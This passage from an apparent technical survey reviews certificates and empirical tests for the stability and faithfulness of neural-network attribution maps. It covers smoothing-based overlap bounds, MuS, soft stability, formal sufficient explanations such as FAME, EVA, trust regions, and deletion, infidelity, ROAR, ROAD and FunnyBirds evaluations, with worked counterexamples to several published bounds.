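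| Shift ε | Bound, r = 1.5 | Bound, r = 2.5 | Bound, r = 3.5 | Shared volume, r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.303 | 10⁻¹⁶⁹ |
| 1.0 | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 10⁻⁶⁷⁶ |
| 2.0 | 0.175 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 10⁻²⁷⁸⁶ |

The shared volume is so small that V_U/V_S is 2 in every cell, and the formula reduces to ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + 4M²). This expression does not contain ε, so the values in each column should be identical for the same images. But the values in the last column of bounds fall from 0.303 to 0.205, a drop that cannot come from the formula.

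The formula is also wrong. Wang and Kong assume that the worst change to h is at right angles to it, but a change that also shortens h turns it further. If h has length 1 and the change has length 0.5, the formula gives a minimum cosine of 0.894, but the true minimum is 0.866. Once the change can be longer than h, it can reverse the map and bring the cosine down to −1. Here the change can have length 2M, while h can't be longer than M because it is an average of maps no longer than M. The argument therefore gives no lower bound on ImageNet at these radii.

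The results on handwritten digits also contradict the printed formula. Since h is never longer than M, the formula cannot exceed 0.464 for these images at ε = 0.5 and r = 3.5, yet the table lists values up to 0.639. The M used in the experiments was evidently not a true upper limit. None of the 200,000 attacked digits in each test fell below the stated bounds, but that only shows the attacks did not find the worst case.

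The overlap idea works with enough noise. The corrected argument holds only if the balls share more than half their volume, so r must be at least 288 times ε. Guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 at ε = 0.10 would require an r of about 70, which corresponds to σ = 0.18, even in the best case, where the map is practically the same on every noisy copy. Anani and colleagues use σ = 0.15 for the same radius, so at best the two certificates require similar amounts of noise.

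### Bounds without noise

Some bounds apply to the ordinary map, which smoothing leaves unprotected. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that hide features, including Occlusion and RISE. They assume that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. Each of Occlusion's scores is a difference between two predictions, so it can change by at most 2L‖δ‖₂. Over all d features this gives

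‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖δ‖₂.

For RISE, which averages predictions instead of subtracting them, the factor is √d. These factors apply when the hidden features take a fixed value or values from other inputs. If the replacements depend on the visible features, the bound gets larger, because a small change in the image can also change the replacements.

This bound holds for every perturbation size and needs no noisy copies, but L is hard to compute for a large network. Lin and colleagues call their results overly conservative in many cases, because L describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space.

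Small changes in the scores can still reverse the ranking. The two-pixel network from the first section, which returns the larger of its inputs, has L = 1. With a baseline of 0, Occlusion gives the scores (0.01, 0) for the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 0.01) for the input (0.99, 1). The map changes by only 0.014, within the limit of 0.04, but the two pixels swap ranks.

Lin and colleagues also bound how much a map can change when the network changes, for example through compression. If two networks' outputs differ by at most a small amount on every input, their removal-based maps must also be similar. The pixel certificate covers only changes to the image.

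L alone cannot certify a gradient map, because the map depends on how fast the slope changes. Levine and colleagues describe Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) as using the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so the ordinary gradient map stays exactly the same within a radius equal to the distance to the nearest edge. In the two-pixel network at (1, 0.99), that distance is 0.007. This guarantee is stronger than any similarity score, but it requires a piecewise linear network and a calculation of where its pieces end. Levine and colleagues say their own method needs less computation, which they present as an advantage at ImageNet scale.

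Wicker and colleagues (2023) pass intervals of possible input values forwards and backwards through the network to bound the gradient over a whole region. If the region around (1, 0.99) includes the corner at (1, 1), each pixel's gradient can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The interval is correct, but we can't tell from it which pixel matters more.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines ranking thickness for a pair of features as the average gap between their scores on straight lines from the image to nearby images, then averages this over all pairs of a top-k feature and a lower-ranked one. Ranking thickness resembles a bound of this kind, but it is not a certificate because an average can be positive even when the gap is negative at some of the points, and an attacker looks for those points.

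Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound on the thickness, equal to the gap at the original image minus a term for the curvature there. They write that it holds even when the nearby image is adversarial. In the two-pixel network, the gap at (1, 0.99) is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the thickness should be at least 1. But halfway along the line to (0.99, 1) the gap changes to −1, so the average gap is 0. The bound fails because it uses the curvature only at the starting point. Thickness may still be useful as a training objective, which is how Chen and colleagues mainly use it.

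These bounds mostly derive the stability of the map from the stability of the network. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove in general that a robust model has robust explanations. For other models, they show that smoothing the model by composing it with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that these explanations may be less faithful to the original model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* links robustness to faithfulness, which is therefore plausible when the model itself is robust but doubtful when the user has added the robustness by smoothing.

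### What one number hides

Anani and colleagues' first objection is correct for all of these numbers. A reader cannot tell from an overlap of 80% which pixels are stable, but can often work it out from the smoothed scores used to compute the overlap. In the six-pixel example, L(0.85) = 0.644 is also larger than the third score, so the top two pixels can only change places with each other. A user who has computed an overlap certificate can run this check on each pixel without extra network passes and colour the map accordingly. The coloured map also answers much of the second objection, that there is nothing to look at.

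The third objection applies to cosines and distances, but hardly to top-K overlap. If one pixel in a map scores 1,000 and the other 50,175 score 1, dropping the large score to 0 gives a cosine of 0.22 between the old and new maps, although 50,175 scores are unchanged. The top-K overlap loses at most one pixel. Distances can also understate a change. In an image example from *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a changed map at an l2 distance of 0.07 kept 36% of the top 50 features, while another at a distance of 0.10 kept 92%.

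An overlap certificate can also succeed where the pixel certificate abstains. Suppose that, with σ = 0.15, 50 of 100 pixels are among the top 40% on 70% of noisy copies, and the other 50 are on 10%. At τ = 0.75, the pixel certificate marks no pixel as important, however many copies the user draws. The overlap certificate guarantees that the first 50 pixels remain the 50 highest-ranked for every perturbation up to 0.135, because it compares the two groups with each other rather than comparing each pixel with a fixed threshold. The overlap certificate is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether the most important region could change.

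A single number is also convenient for ranking methods or setting a minimum standard. Anani and colleagues use one themselves, %certified, which does not show which pixels abstained either. Their certified map contains more information than the overlap alone, but their comparison of twelve methods relies largely on summaries of the map.

All these certificates concern changes to the map, not whether it marks the right pixels. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of guarantee called soft stability. They criticise earlier stability certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and often being too conservative. Soft stability is instead a probabilistic guarantee that users can estimate from samples for any attribution method.

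## Certificates that the marked features are enough

Some certificates keep the map fixed and prove that the network's predicted label stays the same when unmarked features appear or change, as long as the marked features keep their values. The marked features are then sufficient for the label, at least against the changes that the proof covers.

Sufficiency depends on the network, so it is closer to faithfulness than map stability is. The centred disc from the first section is a map that never changes, but it is not sufficient on any image where pixels outside the disc can change the label. Sufficiency is only part of faithfulness, because the whole image is always sufficient and even a smaller sufficient set can contain pixels that the network ignores. The size of the set therefore matters as much as the proof.

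### Adding patches to a masked image

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), Xue, Alur and Wong begin with a photograph that a vision transformer labels "goldfish" with 99% confidence. They divide it into 64 square patches and rank these with SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. With only the top quarter of the patches visible, the label is still "goldfish", at 96%, but adding one more patch changes it to "axolotl".

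An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if adding up to r unmarked patches to the masked image never changes the label. Jin and colleagues call this hard stability. An explanation is decrementally stable with radius r if removing up to r unmarked patches from the full image never changes the label. A guarantee for additions of any size would be much harder to check, since 48 unmarked patches can be combined in about 280 trillion ways.

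Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) makes small radii provable by averaging the network's class probabilities h over randomly masked copies of the input:

f(x) = E[h(x ⊙ s)],

where the random mask s keeps each patch with probability λ. Suppose two inputs differ only in that one shows r extra patches. A random mask makes them identical unless it keeps at least one of those patches, which happens with probability at most rλ. Each class probability can therefore change by at most rλ. The leading class A may lose that much while the runner-up B gains it, so the label is safe up to

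r = (f_A − f_B)/(2λ).

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is 0.25, r is 1.4, so the certificate covers one added patch. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so r can't be above 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.25 the limit is two patches, whether the image has 64 patches, as in Xue and colleagues' tests, or 196, as in Jin and colleagues'.

Gaussian noise on the mask would not work here, because it would make hidden patches partly visible. MuS gives each patch a fixed position on a circle, shifts all the positions together by one random amount, and keeps a patch visible if it lands in a certain arc of length λ. Only 64 different masks can occur, so 64 forward passes give the average without sampling error. The guarantee still holds because its proof depends only on each patch's probability of staying visible, not on independence between patches.

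The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. When an explanation marks a quarter of the patches and λ is 0.25, the network receives about a sixteenth of the image on each pass. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs to prepare for this. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet-50 and less for the transformers. The certified radii were also far smaller than the radii at which attacks failed, which often reached half of the image. The true radii lie between the two.

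An exhaustive check is a serious alternative to MuS when only one or two patches are added. If an explanation marks 49 of 196 patches, there are 10,878 ways to add one or two of the others. At 2,000 images a second, testing them all takes about five seconds and can prove hard stability at radius 2 for the original network. Xue and colleagues ran such a check for single patches. MuS needs far fewer passes but reduces accuracy.

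### How often the label survives

Soft stability requires the label to stay the same for most additions of unmarked features, rather than all of them. Jin and colleagues define the stability rate S_r as the probability that the label stays the same after adding a set of up to r unmarked features, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets, so hard stability corresponds to a rate of 1.

Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) draws N random additions, runs the original network on each, and reports the share that keep the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

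N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 2.996/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. The number doesn't depend on the size of the image or on r. But an error of 0.1 is coarse for a single image, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 14,979 samples.

Jin and colleagues applied SCA to a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, and to the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts. Each explanation marked the top quarter of the features. On images, SHAP and LIME had the highest stability rates. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly masked copies of the image. Integrated Gradients and MFABA, a newer gradient-based method, had lower rates, though still higher than a random choice of patches. On RoBERTa, the methods' stability rates differed little.

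LIME and SHAP may outperform gradient methods on the stability rate partly because they score features by hiding parts of the input, and the stability rate also measures how the network responds when parts are hidden. Gradient methods instead measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

SCA also has a version for hard stability. If all the sampled additions keep the label, its theorem guarantees, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of all possible additions change it. This is weaker than a worst-case proof. With 147 unmarked patches and r = 1, there are 148 possible additions, counting the empty one, so up to 14 patches could still each change the label by themselves.

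Suppose only one of the 147 unmarked patches changes the prediction when added. The explanation then has no hard stability, but SCA's 150 random samples miss that patch 36% of the time. An attacker would look for that patch. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their certificates "statistical rather than robustly adversarial". At r = 1, testing each of the 147 patches once takes fewer passes than SCA and determines with certainty whether any of them changes the prediction.

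This also qualifies their finding that SCA certifies more than MuS. MuS gives no guarantee when more than 1/(2λ) features are added, while SCA gives useful figures even when half the image is added. But SCA's figures describe how the original network responds to typical additions, whereas MuS's guarantee covers the worst addition for a smoothed network.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rates with little loss of accuracy, and the ResNets gained most. To explain this, Jin and colleagues write the network's output as a sum of terms, each of which counts only if a certain set of features is visible. Smoothing multiplies a term that needs k features by λᵏ, so interactions among many features shrink most.

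Their theorem is less convincing, because it treats the distance to the decision boundary as fixed, while smoothing usually shrinks that distance too. If a network adds up one contribution per visible patch and decides by the sign of the total, smoothing multiplies the total by λ and changes no labels. The theorem's lower bound on the stability rate improves even though the rate itself stays the same.

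### Proofs that cover every change within a range

Formal explanations allow the unmarked features to vary continuously instead of hiding them. In the definition that Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use, a set X of features is sufficient if

for every x′ in Ω(x): x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X ⇒ x′ has the same label as x.

The region Ω(x) usually contains every input whose values each differ from those of the original by at most ε. All the unmarked features may change at once, in the worst possible combination. The guarantee applies to the original network, and it holds with certainty because it involves no random sampling.

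A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no sufficient set is smaller. An input can have several minimal sets. Suppose a classifier assigns class A when x₁ + x₂ > 1, the input is (1, 1) and each feature can vary by up to ε = 0.6. If only one feature varies, the sum stays at or above 1.4, but if both vary, it can fall to 0.8. So {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal, and which one the user gets depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the features.

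The simplest algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It lets the feature vary, together with all those it has already freed, and calls a verifier, which computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over every other class. If the bound is positive, the feature stays free. If not, the verifier can split the problem in two, with one ReLU on in one half and off in the other, and try again on each half. The number of pieces can double with every split, so practical verifiers stop after a time limit.

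*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates this with a small nine-input tumour classifier. The verifier proves that x₁ to x₅ can vary together, finds a counterexample for x₆, runs out of time on x₇, proves that x₈ can vary along with x₁ to x₅, and runs out of time again on x₉. The explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}. It is sufficient, but x₇ and x₉ may be in it only because the verifier was too slow.

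Their alternative lists such features separately as unknowns and lets them vary in all later steps, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, x₇ becomes an unknown, and x₈ and x₉ both produce counterexamples. But the verifier had already proved in the first run that x₈ can vary safely with x₁ to x₅. The result therefore violates their definition, which requires that the verifier can't extend the freed set by any single feature. The counterexample for x₈ shows only that x₈ matters when x₇ varies too.

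The approach scales to much larger networks. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier methods could compute truly minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, the ordinary procedure found no counterexamples after hours of computation per image, while theirs found some.

### Freeing many pixels at once

FAME tests pixels together rather than one at a time. It computes a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. Each bound starts negative, and letting a pixel vary raises it by at most a known amount. A set of pixels can safely vary together if their combined increases do not bring any rival's bound above zero.

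Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals, whose bounds leave budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing each of three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these budgets. Their greedy method frees the third pixel first, because its largest share of either budget is the smallest. It can then free the first pixel, for totals of 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel too would raise the first total to 12, above the budget of 10, so that pixel stays in the explanation. After each round FAME recomputes the bounds, which become tighter as fewer pixels remain undecided.

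The table compares it with VERIX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact verifier. The numbers are per-image averages for small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST, with ε = 0.05) and traffic signs (GTSRB, with ε = 0.01).

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
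| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME is faster on its own in every row and gives smaller explanations in three of the four. The exception is the fully connected traffic-sign network, where a single round of FAME without refinement left only 243 features. This result is odd because refinement should only free more features.

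The largest test used ResNet-2B, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels, with changes of up to two grey levels per colour value. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed about five pixels, and repeated refinement freed an average of 476 in 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. But Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The extra step in that procedure can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images.

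Either way, the explanation contains between 53% and 76% of the image, too much to show a reader what the network relied on. The network is also not the largest with a formal explanation. De Palma and colleagues had already explained CIFAR-10 images too, using state-of-the-art networks.

A deeper problem is that these sets may not show which pixels the network used. If no change of up to ε anywhere in the image can alter the label, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation marks nothing, even though the network used some of the pixels. The comparison with VERIX+ leaves such images out. With a small ε, a formal explanation mainly shows which pixels must stay fixed to prevent an adversarial change. Identifying the evidence the network used would require a much larger ε, where the bounds are usually too loose to free many pixels.

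### Ranking regions with verified bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), use the same kind of bounds to compute an attribution map. Their method, EVA, divides the image into a 12 by 12 grid. Let c be the predicted class and B the set of allowed changes. The adversarial overlap is

AO(B) = max over c′ ≠ c of (upper bound on f_c′ − lower bound on f_c).

If it is negative, no allowed change can alter the label. The score of a region u is the amount by which the overlap falls when u must keep its original values:

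EVA(u) = AO(B) − AO(B_u).

Suppose that, when the whole image may vary, the score for "dog" can fall to 2 and the score for "cat" can rise to 5, an overlap of 3. If fixing the dog's head changes these bounds to 4 and 3, the overlap falls to −1 and the head gets a score of 4. The head is then also a provably sufficient set.

Most EVA scores don't come with such a proof. Each overlap is a guaranteed upper bound, but the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a guaranteed bound, and loose bounds can distort the ranking. Consistent with this, Fel and colleagues found that tighter bounds improved EVA's result in a deletion test on MNIST. The test removes the top-ranked regions first and records how fast the class score falls. EVA scored 0.148 with the loosest bounds and 0.089 with the tightest, where lower is better.

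For ImageNet, they estimate the range of values at a late layer from random samples and use verified bounds only for the rest of the network. Samples can't establish the full range, so this version has no guarantee, as they acknowledge. It still did well on several measures but took 6,454 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.36 seconds for the plain gradient.

### Where an explanation stays accurate

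Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, also keep the explanation fixed, but they treat it as a formula that predicts the network's output. If g is the network and e the explanation, fidelity at an input x is

1 − |g(x) − e(x)|.

The trust region is the largest cube around the original input in which fidelity stays above a threshold, usually 0.75.

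The two-pixel network from the first section, which returns the larger of its inputs, shows that an unstable map can still be a good approximation over a fairly large region. At (1, 0.99) its gradient map is (1, 0), which corresponds to the formula e(x) = x₁. The map reverses to (0, 1) only 0.007 away. But the formula stays within 0.25 of the network's output as long as neither input changes by more than 0.13, because the two pixels have nearly equal values there.

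The algorithm, Ecertify, needs only the network's outputs. It tests a cube with up to Q queries, enlarges it if every query passes, shrinks it if one fails, and repeats this ten times. The simplest strategy spreads the queries evenly. Two others sample around random centres, and one of these concentrates on the centres with the lowest fidelity. For even sampling, the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

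1 − exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the region with fidelity within ε of that minimum. Nobody knows F, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same queries. If failures occupy one ten-thousandth of the cube, 10,000 even queries miss them all 37% of the time. Like SCA, this is a statement about typical points and not a defence against an attacker.

In the synthetic test, the true half-width of the cube is 1/d in d dimensions. With ten dimensions and 10,000 queries, one strategy returned 0.117 instead of 0.1, so fidelity was below the threshold in part of the certified region. In 10,000 dimensions, all three strategies came close to the true value, which is hard to reconcile with the described setup. In a cube twice as wide as the true one, fidelity fails only where the 10,000 coordinates sum to more than 1 or less than −1. For a random point, this sum has a standard deviation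 of about 0.012, so random queries should almost never find a failure.

On real data, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that trust regions for LIME were typically much wider than those for SHAP. On a set of credit applications, reusing LIME explanations within their regions cut the number of queries by more than 80%. A wide region makes an explanation reusable, but doesn't show that the explanation marks the right features.

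A true proof is possible if the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. A linear explanation with weights a that is exact at the original input then has an error of at most (‖a‖ + L) times the distance from that input. In the two-pixel example, this proves that the error is below 0.25 within a distance of 0.125, without any queries.

### The kinds of certificate

| Certificate | What varies | What stays fixed | What the user can conclude |
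|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel certificate | The whole image, within an l2 radius | The attribution method and K | Each certified pixel keeps its majority class in the smoothed map, with a stated probability |
| Top-K overlap | The whole image, within an l2 radius | The attribution method and K | At least a certain number of the top pixels stay at the top of the smoothed map |
| MuS | Up to r unmarked patches, added or removed | The marked patches | The smoothed classifier's label never changes |
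| SCA, soft stability | Random additions of up to r features | The marked features | The share of additions that keep the original network's label, within a stated error and confidence |
| SCA, hard stability | Random additions of up to r features | The marked features | At most a share ε of additions change the label, with a stated confidence |
| Formal explanations, including FAME | All unmarked features, by up to ε each | The marked features | The original network's label never changes |
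| EVA with fully verified bounds | Everything outside one region, by up to ε | That region | An upper limit on any rival class's lead, but no guarantee for the ranking of regions |
| Trust region | The whole input, within a cube | The explanation, used as a formula | The formula probably stays accurate throughout the cube |

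## Measuring faithfulness

The certificates for marked features prove something about the label, but most researchers measure faithfulness by experiment. They alter the pixels that a map ranks highest and record how the network's output changes.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests of this kind together with the attribution method. The deletion test works as follows:

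1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels that remain, a fixed number of them, to zero.
3. Run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Here are invented curves for two maps of one image, with a fifth of the pixels changed at each step:

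| Share of pixels changed | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Area** | **0.240** | **0.450** | **0.695** | **0.475** |

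The first area is 0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2) = 0.24. The first and last values are halved because each belongs to only one step. Map A scores better on both tests.

The insertion test restores pixels onto a blurred image because, on a plain background, they would form patches with sharp edges, and the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. The deletion test does not use blurring because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

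On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE had the best scores of four methods, 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677. RISE has a built-in advantage in the deletion test, since its masks also set pixels to zero.

The area also depends on how confident the network is. A less confident network lowers both curves, whatever the quality of the map. Insertion scores are better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better on ResNet-50, as one would expect of the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion.

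The two tests can also rank methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, against 0.28 for LRP with the ε-rule. But LRP did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the shape of the maps. With a sharp map, the most important detail is removed early, which helps in deletion, while a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence, which helps in insertion. The paper recommends deletion because that test starts from the real image. This advantage soon fades as pixels are removed, because the later images are mostly black.

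### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the size of the scores as well as their order. They treat the map h(x) as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change I, drawn at random from a distribution that the user chooses. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

INFD = E[(I·h(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

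A lower score is better, and the choice of input changes can decide which method scores best. In the earlier example of min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. The formula uses attributions per unit of input, so the Integrated Gradients value becomes 0.5.

| Change I | Actual fall in output | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
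| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove more general versions of this. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is the best possible explanation. For setting one feature at a time to zero, the best is single-feature occlusion, and a certain distribution over sets of features gives the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. For one fixed change, from the image to a baseline, every complete explanation has an infidelity of zero. For images, they suggest removing random square patches, because the network loses little information when scattered pixels disappear.

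The infidelity metric requires attribution magnitudes, which a pixel-certified map lacks. Tests that use only the order of the pixels, such as deletion, suit such a map better.

### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that an image with thousands of blacked-out pixels doesn't look like anything in the training data. The network's confidence may fall because the image is strange, even if the blacked-out pixels were unimportant.

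Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was evidently still there.

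RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by computing maps for every training and test image and replacing the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. It then trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images at each level. If the method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. Two controls, a random ranking and a simple edge detector, rank the pixels without using the network.

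Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than the random ranking on three datasets and at every level. Plain SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squared maps of the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps. Squaring a single map helped only slightly.

ROAR removes much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it measures whether a new network can learn the task without the marked pixels, not whether the original network used them. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the network uses only the first. A faithful map marks only that pixel, but deleting it doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, because the second pixel carries the same information. A map that wrongly marks both would score higher. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking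 for sudden drops in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

Hooker and colleagues' own validation example shows the same gap between data and model. It fits a linear model to 16 features, which all share a strong common disturbance and of which only four carry information about the label. Removing the 12 uninformative features before the other four quickly ruins the original model but does no harm after retraining, which they take as proof that the test without retraining is wrong. But a least-squares model does use those 12 features. Because they contain the disturbance without the signal, the model can subtract the disturbance from the other four. The deletion test therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features, even though a retrained model could do without them, as ROAR showed.

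### Better filling-in

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. If the removed pixels all get the same colour, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. For example, a map that marks a bird may leave a bird-shaped hole. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on only the shapes of the regions removed from small CIFAR-10 photographs. With one method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A good map can therefore get a bad ROAR score because its mask reveals the class, which may partly explain why some methods did worse than random.

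To make the missing pixels hard to detect, they set each one to a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve all the equations together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern.

To test this filling-in, they ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The table gives the correlation between rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

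| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference, Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds per method instead of 3,903. Their evidence is narrower than it looks, because the eight methods they tested were only Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three averaged versions of each.

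Changing the filling also changed how averaged maps ranked. Yeh and colleagues prove that moderate averaging over nearby images can improve fidelity. Under ROAR, SmoothGrad did no better than a single map and often did worse. With Rong and colleagues' filling, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came first among the four versions in both removal orders, and the squared and variance versions came last. The datasets differ, but even on CIFAR-10, the SmoothGrad version came last when the most important pixels were removed first and filled with a constant colour. So these tests don't settle whether averaging makes a map more or less faithful.

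Blurry maps may have an unfair advantage in both ROAR and ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards them in both tests. An earlier ROAR experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also suggests this bias. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the method proposed there, but blurring that method's maps closed the gap. This is probably because a blurry map removes whole patches, while a sharp one leaves pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the higher score is hard to attribute to greater faithfulness. Maps from RISE and from the final layer are smooth by construction and should benefit from the same bias.

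### Images with a known answer

Another approach is to build a dataset in which removing something leaves a normal image. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

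A part's importance is how far the class score falls when the same scene is rendered without it. Each map also ranks the parts by the total attribution it assigns to each. The map's score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by importance, so chance level is 0.5. If a map swaps the two most important of the five parts and ranks the rest correctly, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

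Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, and all were weak on this measure. The methods often found the important parts but couldn't rank them reliably. The order of the methods also changed between networks, for example for RISE and Input × Gradient. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

However, the correct importance of each part is only partly known. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing one of them changes the output little, so the test gives both a low importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that treats each part separately. Invented birds on simple backgrounds are also much easier to recognise than birds in photographs. Still, no other test here separates the importance of a removed part so cleanly from the effect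 of making the image look strange.

### Whether the measures agree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. One is infidelity. The other two come from work on text and test a selected set of features R:

- sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R), where lower is better;
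- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), where higher is better.

This sufficiency is a measured drop in confidence, with none of the guarantees that the certificates for marked features provide.

A hypothetical network illustrates how the reversal happens. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the muzzle and ears are both visible, 0.5 if the tail is visible but the muzzle and ears are not both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The photograph shows all three features.

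| Marked feature | Only this feature visible | Sufficiency | This feature removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tail | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| muzzle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

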